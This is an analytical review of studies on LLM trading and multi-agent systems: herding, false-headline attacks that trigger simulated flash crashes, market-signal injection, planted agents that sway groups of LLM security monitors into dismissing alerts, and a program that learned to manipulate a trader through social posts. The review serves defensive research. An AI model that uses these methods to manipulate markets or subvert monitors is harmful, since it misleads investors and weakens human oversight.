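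Part of the reason is that the agents mostly made the mistake of considering only their own hints and overlooking what earlier trades revealed about other traders' hints. In one case, four of the previous six traders had bought and one had sold, and the price stood at 62. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned that a bad hint made the asset worth 30 and chose to sell. Given the earlier trades, the asset was worth 83 even with a bad hint.

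The mistake was also easy to change. After Hansen and Lee told the agents when herding would be profitable, the agents herded in 47% of decisions and earned more on average. A firm that tuned its agents for profit might therefore remove some of their resistance to herding.

The larger problem is that the experiment gives each trader a separate hint. If the hints differ, agents that follow them will make different trades, which steadies the market. A false headline gives every agent the same hint. In the slow-price version, three of the four models followed their hints every time, so one false hint sent to all of those agents would have made them trade the same way. This would not be herding by Hansen and Lee's definition, because no agent would be copying another. Economists call it spurious herding. Hansen and Lee leave the question of shared models to other researchers.

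One side experiment shows how a shared habit can produce identical mistakes. The hints were originally white for good news and blue for bad. When the colours were changed to red for good news and green for bad, agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet got every decision wrong, even though the instructions explained the colours. Agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet were unaffected.

*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) tested language models in laboratory markets that tend to produce bubbles when people trade. The models kept prices near the asset's real value, and their final portfolios were more alike than people's.

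The Federal Reserve result is therefore mainly reassuring about cascades, in which agents respond to each other's sales. It provides little evidence about how many agents will respond to the original false report. Even for cascades, it covers only calm conditions. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) notes that no experiment has yet tested whether herding increases when a market is under stress. Also, an agent that automatically sells when the price falls would join a cascade without copying other agents.

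### Pricing agents

Similarity could make tacit collusion easier, because rival shops that want to raise prices together must each guess what the others will do, and models are good at such guesses. In an experiment by Ballestero and colleagues, even different models matched each other's answers 52% of the time when rewarded for matching, compared with 31% for people.

*Market Signal Injection* (2026) gives more examples of pricing software settling on high prices by itself, including at petrol stations in Germany and among language models that set prices or divide up a market. The agents in these examples arrive at high prices by responding to each other over time. This shows that the bad outcome an attacker would want can occur, but not that a false signal can cause it.

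The test mentioned earlier, in which changing how market data was presented shifted agents' prices, also comes from *Market Signal Injection*. The attacker can reformat or reorder the figures, or add commentary that should be irrelevant because the stated figures already determine demand. Other firms respond to the agent's prices, so the effect spreads to firms whose data the attacker hasn't changed.

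This resembles a cascade more than the collusion trap that Franklin and colleagues describe, where every shop sees the same falsified index. Some prices also fell below cost instead of rising, which would please customers at first but hurt the sellers. The experiment supports the idea that an attacker can disturb a market through one agent's inputs. To test the collusion trap, researchers would have to falsify an index that all the shops use and see whether their prices rise together.

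### Mixing models and adding randomness

If copies of one model behave alike, the obvious remedy is to use several models. Ballestero and colleagues found that pairing different models cut unwanted agreement from 27% to 8%. However, Ross and colleagues' results suggest that changing providers may achieve little, at least among the most capable models.

The tasks probably explain the difference. When a model is asked to name any city, thousands of answers are equally good, so its choice depends on tendencies that vary between models. A report of an arrest gives every model the same reason to sell. Mixing models should therefore protect well against a quirk such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's trouble with colours, but less well against a convincing story.

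Ross and colleagues make a similar point by dividing the leftover variation in an agent's behaviour into three parts, which come from its family of models, the shared environment and the agent itself. Suppose these account for 40%, 40% and 20%. Two agents from the same family then have a correlation of 0.8, and two from different families 0.4. Adding more families can't bring the correlation between agents below 0.4, because all the agents still read the same feed. A false story that every agent sees makes the environment's part larger. Variety in news sources may therefore matter as much as variety in models, if the sources don't repeat each other.

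Randomness directly reduces the correlation between agents' choices, but it is hard to get from a language model. Raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, reduced agreement in Ballestero and colleagues' experiment. Even so, copies still agreed more than people did when they were supposed to differ. Having a model list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random worked better. Copies that did this agreed 12% of the time, compared with 26% for the same models without the list.

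Chong and colleagues gave each agent in the minority game a private random number every round, which it could use or ignore. The correlation among the stronger agents dropped from 0.24 to 0.01 when there were two of them and from 0.25 to 0.09 when there were six, but barely changed when there were three. The stronger agents did not regain their advantage, and when there was only one, it lost the small advantage it had.

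In the logs, the agents mostly ignored the number. They could have used it as a coin toss by choosing side A whenever it was below one half. The stronger agents' choices matched that rule in 58% of cases and the weaker agents' in 52%, when chance alone would give 50%. The weaker agents still mentioned the number in 88% of their explanations. A developer who wants random behaviour should probably put the coin toss in the software around the model.

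Even a real coin toss has to be used at the right rate. In Chong and colleagues' theory, the stronger agents keep an advantage above f* only if each replaces more than

1 − 2e(1 − f) / ((2q − 1)f)

of its choices with coin tosses. With e = 0.1 and q = 0.8, that is half of its choices when the stronger agents make up 40% of the population, and 92% when they make up 80%. By then the owner is paying for a model and ignoring almost everything it recommends. An agent would also have to know how many others use the same model, which competitors have little reason to reveal.

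Assigning roles avoids this waste. Yuan and colleagues had each agent work out a division of labour from the scene in front of it and do the part that matched its role. The success rate was 99.6%, compared with 71.1% when the agents received the same information but tried to predict each other. This suits a team of robots with one owner, but agents at rival brokers have nobody to assign roles and no shared goal that would make them accept one.

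None of these measures helps much where agents lose by acting late. In a bank run, an agent that tosses a coin to decide whether to withdraw risks being at the back of the queue. Owners also can't be relied on to diversify for the common good, because, as Ross and colleagues point out, each gains by running the most capable model available. The minority game suggests an exception where crowding hurts the agents in the crowd, as on a blocked road. Owners whose agents keep losing there have their own reason to switch to a different model.

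## Simulated markets: how many agents it takes for one fake headline to cause a crash

Even if every agent sells on the same false report, the damage depends on how far their combined sales push the price. Wang and Saxena's single-account benchmark could not measure this. A companion study, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), measures how three models trade shares they already own, then puts hundreds of agents that behave the same way into a simulated market where each sale lowers the price for everyone.

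### Selling shares the agent already owns

The three models were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each decision started from a snapshot of a stock's recent prices and the agent's position of 300 shares. The researchers combined three stocks, nine recent price changes from −6% to +6%, and two versions of the position, one just bought and one already down 3%. They showed each combination with and without a headline, for a total of 108 snapshots, and each model answered every snapshot three times. The headline was a single unsourced report that US regulators were investigating the company's accounts.

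When the headline was present, Luna sold in 77% of cases and the other two models sold every time. They nearly always sold the whole position. This fills the largest gap in the single-account benchmark, where the main agent owned no shares to sell.

Without the headline, the models behaved very differently from one another. Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had just fallen 6% and its position was losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall if it had just opened its position, but sometimes sold if the position was already losing money.

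Other bad news had a similar effect. In a smaller test with a profit warning or a chief executive's resignation, DeepSeek sold in at least 25 of 27 cases and Luna in at least 20. These results held when the prompt imitated a trading team, with summaries from analysts and a risk manager who urged caution. In Wang and Saxena's own benchmark, however, a real pipeline of separate agents resisted far better than a single agent, so they go too far in concluding that a team would react like a single agent if one model makes the final trade.

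### Replaying old hoaxes

The researchers also showed the models the four market hoaxes of 2000 to 2023, each attributed to the source where it first appeared. They put the test stock's name into the Emulex press release and changed "Barack Obama" to "the President" in the Associated Press tweet.

| Hoax | Luna sold | DeepSeek sold | Gemini sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulex press release | 100% | 100% | 100% |
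| White House explosions | Almost never | 99% | 96% |
| Pentagon explosion | Almost never | 99% | 90% |
| Free insulin from Eli Lilly | 0% | 25% | 97% |

Luna held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions about the two explosions, and in 307 of those answers it wrote that the report needed confirmation. Yet it usually sold on the report of an investigation, even though that report had no source. An attacker who wanted to make Luna's agents sell would do better to invent news about a company than to invent a national emergency.

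Gemini sold in only 28% of decisions when given the original tweet, which named Obama, and most of its other answers mentioned the 2013 hack or called the report a hoax. Changing that one name raised the share of sell decisions to 96%. Wang and Saxena infer that Gemini drew on training data about the event instead of evaluating the claim. A simpler explanation for some of the answers may be that Obama left office in 2017, so a new report would not place him in the White House. Either way, this resistance would not help against a newly written hoax.

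Testing agents on famous hoaxes can also make them look safer than they are. A developer who replayed the 2013 tweet word for word would have concluded that Gemini was fairly safe.

### How the simulated market works

The market trades one stock for an hour, in one-second steps. The stock's true value stays at $100, so any price below that is an error. In each step, the price moves in proportion to the difference between the number of shares traders want to buy and the number they want to sell, plus a small random change of about a cent.

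Value traders pull the price back towards $100. For every dollar by which the price is too low, they buy 80 shares per second.

The price impact is how much each share sold lowers the price. It starts at $0.0004, so a sale of 300 shares lowers the price by 12 cents. If the price has swung widely in the past minute, the impact can rise to as much as five times that, so the same sale can lower the price by up to 60 cents. Wang and Saxena included this increase because buyers became scarcer as prices swung more widely in the 2010 crash.

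Each agent manages 300 shares, worth $30,000, for one retail investor. It makes a decision every 240 seconds, about as long as TradingAgents, a widely used open-source trading program, took in its fastest configuration. The agents start their cycles at different times, so their orders arrive over about four minutes. They buy or sell with the probabilities measured in the decision test, and an agent that sells does so by placing one order for its whole position.

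With these settings, steady selling of s shares per second lowers the price by about s/80 dollars. For example, if sellers offer 200 shares per second, the price falls until value traders want to buy 200 per second, which happens $2.50 below the true value (80 × 2.5 = 200).

The simulation results match this estimate. A program that sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 per second, lowers the price by 2.6%. Selling 220,000 shares over five minutes lowers it by 9.2%, about as much as in the 2010 crash.

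### Why the crash needs so few agents

In each run, the fake report of an investigation appears after ten minutes and reaches each agent with a probability of 14/15. In a market without agents, the report lowers the price by 0.1%. Wang and Saxena define a flash crash as a fall to at least 5% below the true value. They ran each setting 50 times.

| DeepSeek agents | Runs with a flash crash |
|---|---|
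| 100 | 2% |
| 150 | 30% |
| 200 | 92% |
| 300 or more | 100% |

The rates for Luna and Gemini were within eight percentage points of these. In one run with 400 DeepSeek agents, the price stayed at $100 for four minutes while the agents made their decisions. It then dropped to about $91 and recovered within minutes as value traders bought the cheap shares. In such runs, agents sold 63% of their investors' shares at prices at least 5% too low. With 400 agents, investors ended up 5.2% worse off than if they had held the stock, and with 800 agents, 10.5%.

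The total number of shares does not explain these crashes. The 200 agents own 60,000 shares, half as many as the ten-minute program sells, yet they usually cause a flash crash and the program never does. The agents sell faster, at about 233 shares per second compared with the program's 200, but by the rule above, steady selling at that rate would lower the price by only 2.9%.

The rest of the fall happens because each agent sells 300 shares at once, and by chance several orders sometimes land within a few seconds, before value traders can absorb them. The larger price swings then raise the price impact, so the next order pushes the price down further.

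Wang and Saxena's variations of the model support this explanation. 200 agents never caused a flash crash when the price impact was kept constant, or when each agent split its sale into four smaller orders. With 400 agents, the average rate of selling is enough to lower the price by 5.8%, and neither change prevented a crash in any run.

The agents' schedules matter just as much. Real agents take varying amounts of time per decision, not 240 seconds each. When each agent had its own cycle of between 60 and 600 seconds, the sales spread out and 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of runs. With 600 agents, the crash rate was back up to 97%.

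The crash also doesn't depend on agents reacting to each other's sales. Luna agents never sell in response to a falling price, but they cause about as many crashes as DeepSeek agents. In Franklin and colleagues' terms, this is closer to a congestion trap than to an interdependence cascade, because most of the damage comes from many agents selling at once after reading the same report.

The effects of the replayed hoaxes were consistent with the decision test. After the Emulex release, 200 agents using any of the three models crashed the market in 92% of runs. After either explosion report, 300 DeepSeek or Gemini agents crashed it in every run, while a market of Luna agents did not react.

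### Crashes with no false headline

A cascade did appear when Wang and Saxena replaced the headline with real selling. The ten-minute selling program lowered the price by only 2.6% in a market without agents. With 300 DeepSeek agents, it caused a flash crash in 94% of runs, because agents that were already losing money sold as the price fell. Gemini agents bought some of the cheap shares, and it took 800 Gemini agents to reach a similar crash rate. Luna agents made no difference.

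DeepSeek agents also made a large crash worse. The five-minute program caused a 9.2% fall without them, 17.3% with 400 of them and 23.7% with 800. When 400 agents decided every 60 seconds instead of every 240, the fall reached 35.9%, because more of them sold while the price was still dropping.

An attacker could combine the two effects by publishing a false report on a day when real selling has already weakened the market. Wang and Saxena did not test that combination.

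### Automatic halts, loss limits and second sources

Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 academic trading designs and found none that could stop trading without first waiting for the language model. Seven had released code, and none of it enforced, outside the model, a stop-loss or a limit on position size. These programs are research prototypes that can't place orders by themselves, so a company using one would have to connect it to a broker and could add safeguards then.

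Rules for conventional trading already require some of these controls. US brokers must block orders that exceed set credit or capital limits, and European rules require algorithmic traders to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders. These rules work best when one firm's software runs out of control. They would probably not stop hundreds of investors from each selling $30,000 of shares they own.

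Wang and Saxena tested three controls:

- An automatic halt freezes new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within a minute.
- Hard limits cap each agent at 300 shares and stop it from trading once it has lost 3% of the value of a full position.
- Corroboration lets an agent act on a headline only if a second source confirms it.

The table gives the average of each run's deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

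| Controls | Fake headline | Ten-minute selling program | Five-minute selling program |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| None | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Automatic halt | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Corroboration | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| All three | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

Corroboration works perfectly against the headline because the simulation assumes that every agent checks for a second source and that no second source ever confirms the false report. When the check failed for a random quarter of 800 agents, the market still crashed in 80% to 100% of runs, because 200 agents acting on the report is about as many as it takes to cause a crash. A defence that protects most agents can therefore fail if the population is large enough.

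Checking only the source's name would be weaker still. Wang and Saxena expect that such a check would have accepted all four real hoaxes.

Even with the hard limits, about 6% of runs with 400 agents ended in a flash crash because the limits took effect too late. Agents sold on the headline before they had lost anything, and the limits stopped the remaining agents only after the price had fallen. The automatic halt acted sooner because the first few sales triggered it, regardless of why the agents were selling.

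Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, are less hopeful about such controls. In their mathematical theory, monitoring and circuit breakers can't substitute for measures taken in advance against an irreversible systemic event, and they recommend limiting how many agents depend on one model. Their conclusion assumes that such controls can't intercept the harmful action, but Wang and Saxena's halt blocks orders before they execute. Reducing dependence on one model also achieved little in Wang and Saxena's simulation, where 200 agents divided among the three models still crashed the market in 92% of runs.

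Some support for halts comes from a different setting, Fu and colleagues' simulated debt market. The best results there came from an unpaid standstill agreement, in which lenders promised not to demand repayment and had to give a round's notice before leaving.

### Why a stop-loss made things worse

Investors often try to limit their losses with a stop-loss, an order that sells automatically once the price falls to a chosen level. Wang and Saxena tested stop-losses by changing their 3% limit so that it sold the agent's shares instead of stopping it from trading. The price then fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs.

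The first sales pushed other agents past their 3% limits, and when those agents sold, they pushed still more past theirs. The automatic halt did not help, because stop-loss orders bypassed it. With the halt on, the five-minute selling program still caused a collapse in all 150 runs.

This is a collective action failure. A stop-loss can protect one investor who sells before the price falls further, but when everyone in this market has one at the same level, their own sell orders cause the collapse. After the first few sales, the crash can continue without any agent believing anything false, and no language model is involved.

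The simulation's design probably explains much of the collapse's size. All the agents had the same 3% stop-loss trigger, whereas real investors choose different levels and many don't use a stop-loss. An exchange would probably also halt trading in a stock that was losing half its value.

### Why the exchange's own pause never started

US exchanges already pause trading in a stock after extreme price moves, under a rule called Limit Up-Limit Down. In Wang and Saxena's version, the price can't move more than 5% away from its average over the previous five minutes. If it stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes.

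The fake headline never triggered a pause in 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents. The agents' orders arrived over four minutes, so the five-minute average fell along with the price, which lowered the limit too. The rule made the crash slightly shallower. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the largest price drop averaged 8.2% with the rule and 9.6% without it. The four replayed hoaxes also never triggered a pause in 1,500 runs.

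Steeper falls did trigger the rule. When the five-minute program was selling, trading paused twice per run on average, and the fall with 400 DeepSeek agents shrank from 17.3% to 12.9%. The rule helps against a sudden plunge but can miss a crash that takes a few minutes. Wang and Saxena modelled the limits for large stocks, but their simulated stock behaves like a thinly traded one, so their result is not a forecast for any particular stock.

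### What a halt costs

An automatic halt that reacts to small price falls will sometimes stop trading unnecessarily. The simulated market is so calm without agents that a fall of about 16 cents on a $100 share triggers the halt, and a single agent's sale lowers the price by 12 cents.

In an hour with no shock, the halt froze 400 DeepSeek agents an average of 0.6 times and 400 Gemini agents an average of 2.4 times. Gemini's agents trade more because they buy after small falls. Each freeze lasts ten minutes, so Gemini's agents could be unable to trade for as much as 24 minutes of a calm hour, which many investors would find hard to accept.

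A less sensitive trigger cut false halts to 0.2 an hour for DeepSeek and 1.5 for Gemini. Together with the hard limits, it still kept every fall within 1.5 percentage points of the fall in a market without agents.

Freezing agents could also trap investors in a stock whose true value has dropped. Wang and Saxena tested this by lowering the true value by 8%. Without controls, 400 agents pushed the price 9.6% to 11.1% below the new value, and their investors did worse on average than if they had held the stock. With the halt and the hard limits, the price settled almost exactly at the new value.

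This result depends on the value traders, who immediately know the new value and trade towards it. After a real announcement, nobody knows the right price for some time, and an investor who sells early may do much better than one whose agent is frozen.

### How far the numbers apply to real markets

The figure of 200 to 300 agents applies to a stock whose price falls 2.6% when $12 million of shares are sold over ten minutes. The number rose in proportion to market depth, and a market five times as deep crashed in every run with 1,500 agents. That is about 1% of the agent accounts that Robinhood had reported by September 2026, but all 1,500 would have to hold the same stock and act on the same model's decisions. Crashing the most heavily traded shares would take far more agents.

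The assumption that the headline reaches 14 of every 15 agents is weakly supported. It is based on the share of academic designs that use any news, which doesn't show whether a false post would get past the software that selects their headlines. When the headline reached only half the agents, simulations with 200 agents never crashed the market, while those with 400 always did.

The time between decisions is also uncertain. The 240-second figure comes from a program that runs several agents in turn, but the selling behaviour comes from single model calls, which would normally take much less time. Agents that react within seconds would sell closer together, so it would take fewer of them to cause a crash. Agents that check the news once a day would spread their sales over many hours and might not cause a crash.

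Wang and Saxena measured each model's behaviour from only nine answers for each combination of price change, position and headline. The small sample hardly affects the headline results, because DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time, but it greatly affects the estimates of how models react to falling prices. When the researchers resampled the nine answers, 800 Gemini agents turned the ten-minute program into a flash crash in between 0% and 100% of runs.

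They also ran a version in which Luna made a fresh decision for each agent during the ten minutes after the headline, using prices that the other agents had already moved. With 200 agents, the market crashed in 9 of 10 runs, the same rate as with the measured probabilities. The measured probabilities therefore seem to represent Luna's reaction to the headline well.

The agents are more alike than real investors' agents would be. To vary them, Wang and Saxena wrote prompts for five kinds of investor, including a day trader, a cautious retiree and a saver who buys and holds. The saver and an investor who looked for cheap stocks tended to keep their shares, and 200 DeepSeek agents with these prompts crashed the market in 4% of runs, down from 92%. Varying the investors' goals protected the market better than varying the models, but with 400 agents it still crashed in every run.

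One of the five new prompts told the agent to follow price trends, which made some of Luna's agents sell when prices fell. As a result, 400 Luna agents turned the ten-minute selling program into a flash crash in every run, which had never happened with the original prompt.

Results from such prompts warrant some caution. *Shared Perception, Individual Decisions* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI traders place smaller orders when their prompts describe more cautious investors. In five of the six cases, at least one step towards a more cautious description led to larger orders. In one case, the average order grew from 0.26% to 2.10% of the trader's wealth between the two most cautious descriptions. Rewording a description without changing its meaning could also change how the agents traded. The study used a small model, so larger ones may follow such descriptions better.

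The simulated agents don't learn, and nobody publishes a denial. In a real market, some traders would recognise the hoax and warn others, and the prospect of a quick profit would attract more buyers. The simulation partly allows for this, because its value traders behave as if they knew from the start that the headline was false. But it fixes how fast they buy at a given price, and the result depends heavily on that rate. With twice the demand from value traders, 200 agents never caused a crash.

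In a real market, professional investors who believe the report, or are unsure about it, may also wait before they buy, so the price could fall further and stay low for longer than in the simulation.

### Other simulated markets

Some market models include this loss of buyers. In *Behavioral Prior Elicitation via LLM for Heterogeneous-Agent Bitcoin Flash-Crash Simulation* (2026), each market maker, a trader who normally stands ready to buy and sell, withdraws its offers when prices become too volatile. *Herding and Liquidity in Order-Book Markets* (2026), which involves no AI, studies imitation among traders. When 90% of the traders imitated others strongly, the market had no buyers or no sellers about a third of the time. Wang and Saxena's market can't run out of buyers or sellers this way because its value traders never leave, so it may understate how bad a crash could become.

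In Ross and colleagues' market, false commentary made AI traders push prices away from the true value, but comments that pointed in different directions did little harm. This is consistent with Wang and Saxena's results on the main point, and it suggests that agents cope better with conflicting comments than with unanimous ones.

In Wang and Saxena's simulation, the price recovers within minutes because value traders buy from the agents. In Ross and colleagues' market, at the highest share of AI traders, no other traders are left to correct the price, and the false commentary continues in every round. The same kind of attack could therefore cause either a brief crash or a lasting error, depending on how long the false information continues and how much money is held by traders who do not rely on it.

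Ross and colleagues' market can't be used to work out how many agents an attack needs, because it divides the agents' net order by the number of traders. The price therefore responds to the agents' average behaviour, not to how many there are. The researchers also ran each condition with false commentary only three times.

*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* reports stable laboratory markets, in which most of the models also forecast prices better than people did. This seems to be the opposite result, but nobody gave those AI traders false information about the asset. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes less stable examples. In TwinMarket, a simulation with up to 1,000 AI investors and a social network, optimistic beliefs spread until they produced bubbles. Another set of laboratory markets with GPT agents also had bubble-like swings.

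These disagreements are a reason to treat any single threshold as provisional. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of the field, considers flash crashes caused by AI agents plausible but recommends using market simulations to generate hypotheses. Adding agents also doesn't necessarily make a simulation more realistic. As Cao and colleagues expanded TwinMarket from 50 to 500 traders, its prices at first followed the real market more closely, then less closely.

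*AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes a simulation in which a trading program controlled a language model that posted on a simulated social network. Another trader based its decisions on the mood of those posts. Through trial and error, the program learned to manipulate that trader through the posts, and its own profit rose by about 50%. The experiment had only one target, so it does not show that the method would work on many traders, but it suggests that an attacker may not need to work out in advance which story will move the price.

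## Experiments with planted participants and messages that spread between agents

The market simulations mostly put false information into a feed that every agent reads. Many agents also read each other's messages, for example in trading teams, group chats and online marketplaces. An attacker can plant participants that look like ordinary members of these groups, or plant a claim that honest agents then repeat. Either way, false information can reach agents that never saw the original post.

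### When a message keeps spreading

Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, borrow a formula from the study of epidemics. In its simplest form it is

R = d × q,

where d is the number of agents that read each message and q is the chance that a reader passes it on. If R is below 1, each wave of messages is smaller than the last on average, and the spread stops. If R is above 1, the message can keep spreading.

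With ten readers per message, q has to exceed 10% for a message to keep spreading. At 5%, R is 0.5, and on average only one more agent passes on a planted message (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 and so on). At 9%, the average is nine. At 20%, R is 2, so successive waves average 2, 4, 8 and 16 agents. Even then, the message has about a 16% chance of dying out by itself, usually because all ten of the first readers ignore it.

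These figures assume that there are always new readers and that each reader decides independently, but copies of one model may not decide independently. Repetition may raise q, since Chen and colleagues' search agents were more likely to believe a claim that appeared on several pages.

Wu and colleagues developed the formula for unsafe plans that one agent hands to another. They warn that a test of a single handoff can't measure R, and they did not observe a self-sustaining cascade.

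*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) estimates R for teams of six agents that answer factual questions over five rounds while an attacker feeds them false claims. R was 0.86 when the agents formed a ring, 1.13 when every agent read all the others, and 1.21 when a few well-connected agents linked the rest. When every agent has five readers, an R of 1.13 corresponds to a 23% chance that any one reader picks up a false claim from that agent.

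However, Jamshidi calculates these chances from factors such as how confident a claim sounds, rather than counting how often agents repeat it. A team of six also runs out of new readers almost immediately. The direct measurements are mixed. After one compromised agent made false claims in the first round, other agents' adoption rate fell from 18% to 15% in the second. Yet the share of false claims in the team's answers was 28% higher in the last round than in the first. Adoption rose between the first two rounds only when the attacker had also corrupted the fact-checker.

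### Twelve monitors and a committed minority

In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, Magistrali and Shani (2026) tested how far a committed minority can move a group. Twelve copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, acted as security monitors. They all saw the same alert about a large data transfer, and each had to either escalate it to a human or dismiss it.

Each round has 12 meetings between randomly chosen pairs. An agent chooses before it sees its partner's choice, and it remembers its last five meetings. Agents are told they will gain 100 points for matching their partner and lose 50 for differing. After 15 rounds without an attack, the researchers replace some agents with planted ones that always dismiss the alert, usually with an expert-sounding reason.

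The main alert is deliberately ambiguous, so neither choice is clearly wrong. Honest agents dismissed it 53% of the time without an attack and 69% of the time when the attacker had planted six of the twelve agents. That is a modest shift given control of half the group.

The agents resisted more when the instructions contained a clear rule against dismissing an alert with a missing record. Six planted agents that gave reasons raised dismissals from about 1% to 5%.

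Magistrali and Shani also counted how often the honest agents were "captured", meaning that at least three quarters of them dismissed the alert for three rounds in a row. With six planted agents, this happened within 60 rounds in all eight runs. But it also happened in one of eight runs without an attack, and in three of eight when they repeated the runs without an attack, so a capture doesn't prove there was an attacker.

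### Why tests of single agents missed the effect

Two of the alerts were almost identical. In one, a minor log entry was missing, and in the other it had arrived late and matched the records. A single agent dismissed the missing-entry alert 39% of the time and the late-entry alert 34% of the time. A group of twelve agents without an attacker dismissed them about 26% and 54% of the time, respectively, reversing the order and widening the gap from 4 points to 28.

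A single agent's answers do not reflect the feedback in a group, where each agent's choice enters another agent's memory and influences what that agent chooses next. Magistrali and Shani tried to include this feedback by showing a single agent invented histories of past meetings, but the resulting forecast was still 18 points too high for the second alert.

Observing the group before the attack worked much better. The researchers measured how often honest agents dismissed the alert after seeing zero to five dismissals in their last five meetings. They then calculated which dismissal rate would sustain itself once planted agents joined. For example, if four of twelve agents are planted and the honest ones dismiss the alert 65% of the time, about 77% of all choices are dismissals. Honest agents that see this many dismissals dismiss the alert about 65% of the time, so the rate holds steady.

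With two, four and five planted agents, these forecasts were off by less than one percentage point. Guessing 65% every time would have been off by about three points, so the test was not very demanding. The researchers then used the same measurements from twelve agents to forecast larger groups.

| Agents in the group | Planted agents | Forecast dismissals | Measured dismissals |
|---|---|---|---|
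| 12 | 4 | 66% | 63% |
| 12 | 6 | 72% | 69% |
| 24 | 8 | 66% | 63% |
| 24 | 12 | 71% | 68% |
| 48 | 16 | 66% | 63% |
| 48 | 24 | 71% | 67% |

The forecasts were consistently about three points too high, and group size made almost no difference. The effect depended on the planted agents' share of the group, so an attacker who wants the same effect on a group four times as large needs four times as many planted agents. A single false headline, however, can reach any number of readers.

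In one comparison, six planted agents raised dismissals by 14 points when the honest agents couldn't see each other's reasons and by 3 points when they could. But seeing the reasons also made dismissals more common without an attack, and capture still occurred in all six runs.

All of these populations ran on one small model, whose instructions rewarded conforming. Magistrali and Shani also screened Qwen, Gemma and Phi models, but these gave nearly certain answers to most alerts, so the screening could not show whether they would resist group pressure.

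### A promise that one player breaks

*Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) uses a stag hunt, a game that, like a bank run, has both a good and a bad equilibrium. Four agents each send the group one word and then choose to hunt stag or hare. If all four hunt stag, each gets 10 points. An agent that hunts hare gets 3 points whatever the others do, and one that hunts stag while anyone else hunts hare gets 0.

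Without an attacker, all four hunted stag in 77% of rounds, and the average score was 8 points. The researchers then planted one player who always promised "stag" and always hunted hare. Full cooperation fell to 0%, and the honest agents averaged 1.5 points.

The success rate had to fall to 0%, because success requires all four players to hunt stag and the planted player never does. The honest agents' reaction is more informative. In the first round, 98% of them hunted stag. After they had seen the broken promise, 43% did so in the second round and 38% in the fifth.

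The agents would have earned 3 points a round by always hunting hare. The rule therefore accounts for 5 of the 6.5 points they lost, and their continued cooperation for the other 1.5. Agents running Qwen and Llama mostly kept hunting stag and averaged 0.45 points, while those running Mixtral and DeepSeek switched permanently to hare and averaged 2.42.

In another test, the planted player hunted hare only half the time, so all four players could still hunt stag together in the other rounds. If the other three had behaved as they did without an attacker, all four would have hunted stag in at least 38% of rounds, but they did so in 12%. The difference comes from damaged trust, though 20 short games give only a rough estimate of its size.

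The planted player could block cooperation alone only because the game required all four hunters to cooperate. El Mir and colleagues acknowledge that this unanimity rule may exaggerate the damage, and they did not test a less strict one. The result applies best to systems where one participant has a veto, such as a debt agreement that every lender must sign.

Doubt can also stop agents from cooperating, even without a planted player. When El Mir and colleagues told agents that they could see only their neighbours' messages, full cooperation occurred in 5% of rounds. When they hid the same messages without telling the agents, full cooperation occurred in every round. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of telling the agents, because the researchers also asked them whether it was safe to cooperate in the first version and didn't mention the number of players in the second. Still, an attacker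 might be able to disrupt a group just by claiming that some of its messages are missing.

### Planted posts inside a trading team

In a team of trading agents, a false claim can pass from the agent that reads it to the agent that decides. In *Contagion on the Trading Floor*, Sua, Dong and colleagues (2026) planted negative social media posts about Apple in a replay of November 2021. One analyst agent read social media, another read news and a third read company accounts. A coordinator combined their reports into a trading decision.

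The posts made the social media analyst much more pessimistic, but the coordinator's forecast moved only about half as far. The researchers compared this team with a single agent that read everything and with three other layouts. The table shows how much the planted posts changed the month's return, in percentage points.

| Layout | 15% of posts planted | 30% planted | 75% planted |
|---|---|---|---|
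| Single agent | −5.2 | −5.6 | −5.4 |
| Three analysts, one coordinator | −0.6 | −3.2 | −4.4 |
| Two coordinators that confer | −0.3 | −1.4 | −1.4 |
| One coordinator looks for good news, one for bad | −0.5 | −0.6 | −1.3 |
| Three coordinators, each comparing two kinds of evidence | +0.1 | −0.6 | −0.8 |

In the basic team, the damage grew fivefold as the planted share rose from 15% to 30%. The single agent was already badly affected at 15%. Posts that were randomly positive or negative did no harm, so the attack depended on all the posts pointing the same way.

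These results seem to conflict with Wang and Saxena's finding that debate among analysts gave almost no protection. The results probably differ because Wang and Saxena's analysts all read the same poisoned feed, while two of Sua and colleagues' three analysts read only genuine information. In the layout with three coordinators, one compared news with company accounts and ignored social media, and its forecast hardly changed. An attacker who could also plant news would probably remove much of this protection.

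The size of the losses is less reliable than the ranking of the layouts. The test covered only Apple stock in a single month when its price rose, so any push towards selling cost money. In a falling market, the same posts might have raised returns. When the researchers repeated the test with a small Qwen model, the single agent again did worst when the planted proportion was low, and the last two layouts again did best.

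The attacker's posts must also make up a large share of what the analyst reads. Sua and colleagues assume that the planted posts get past the team's filters. For Apple, which people discuss constantly, reaching 30% would be difficult, but it would probably be easier for a small company that few people mention.

### Voices that only seem independent

Reid and colleagues describe how a Sybil attack could work in a marketplace for AI agents. A dishonest seller registers many identities, which vouch for each other and build up clean records. The proposed remedy is to link every agent to a verified person, so that a hundred endorsements from one person count as one.

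This is a scenario rather than an experiment, but Magistrali and Shani's results suggest why the remedy could help. If planted participants' influence depends on their share of a group, limiting each person to one identity makes that influence harder to gain.

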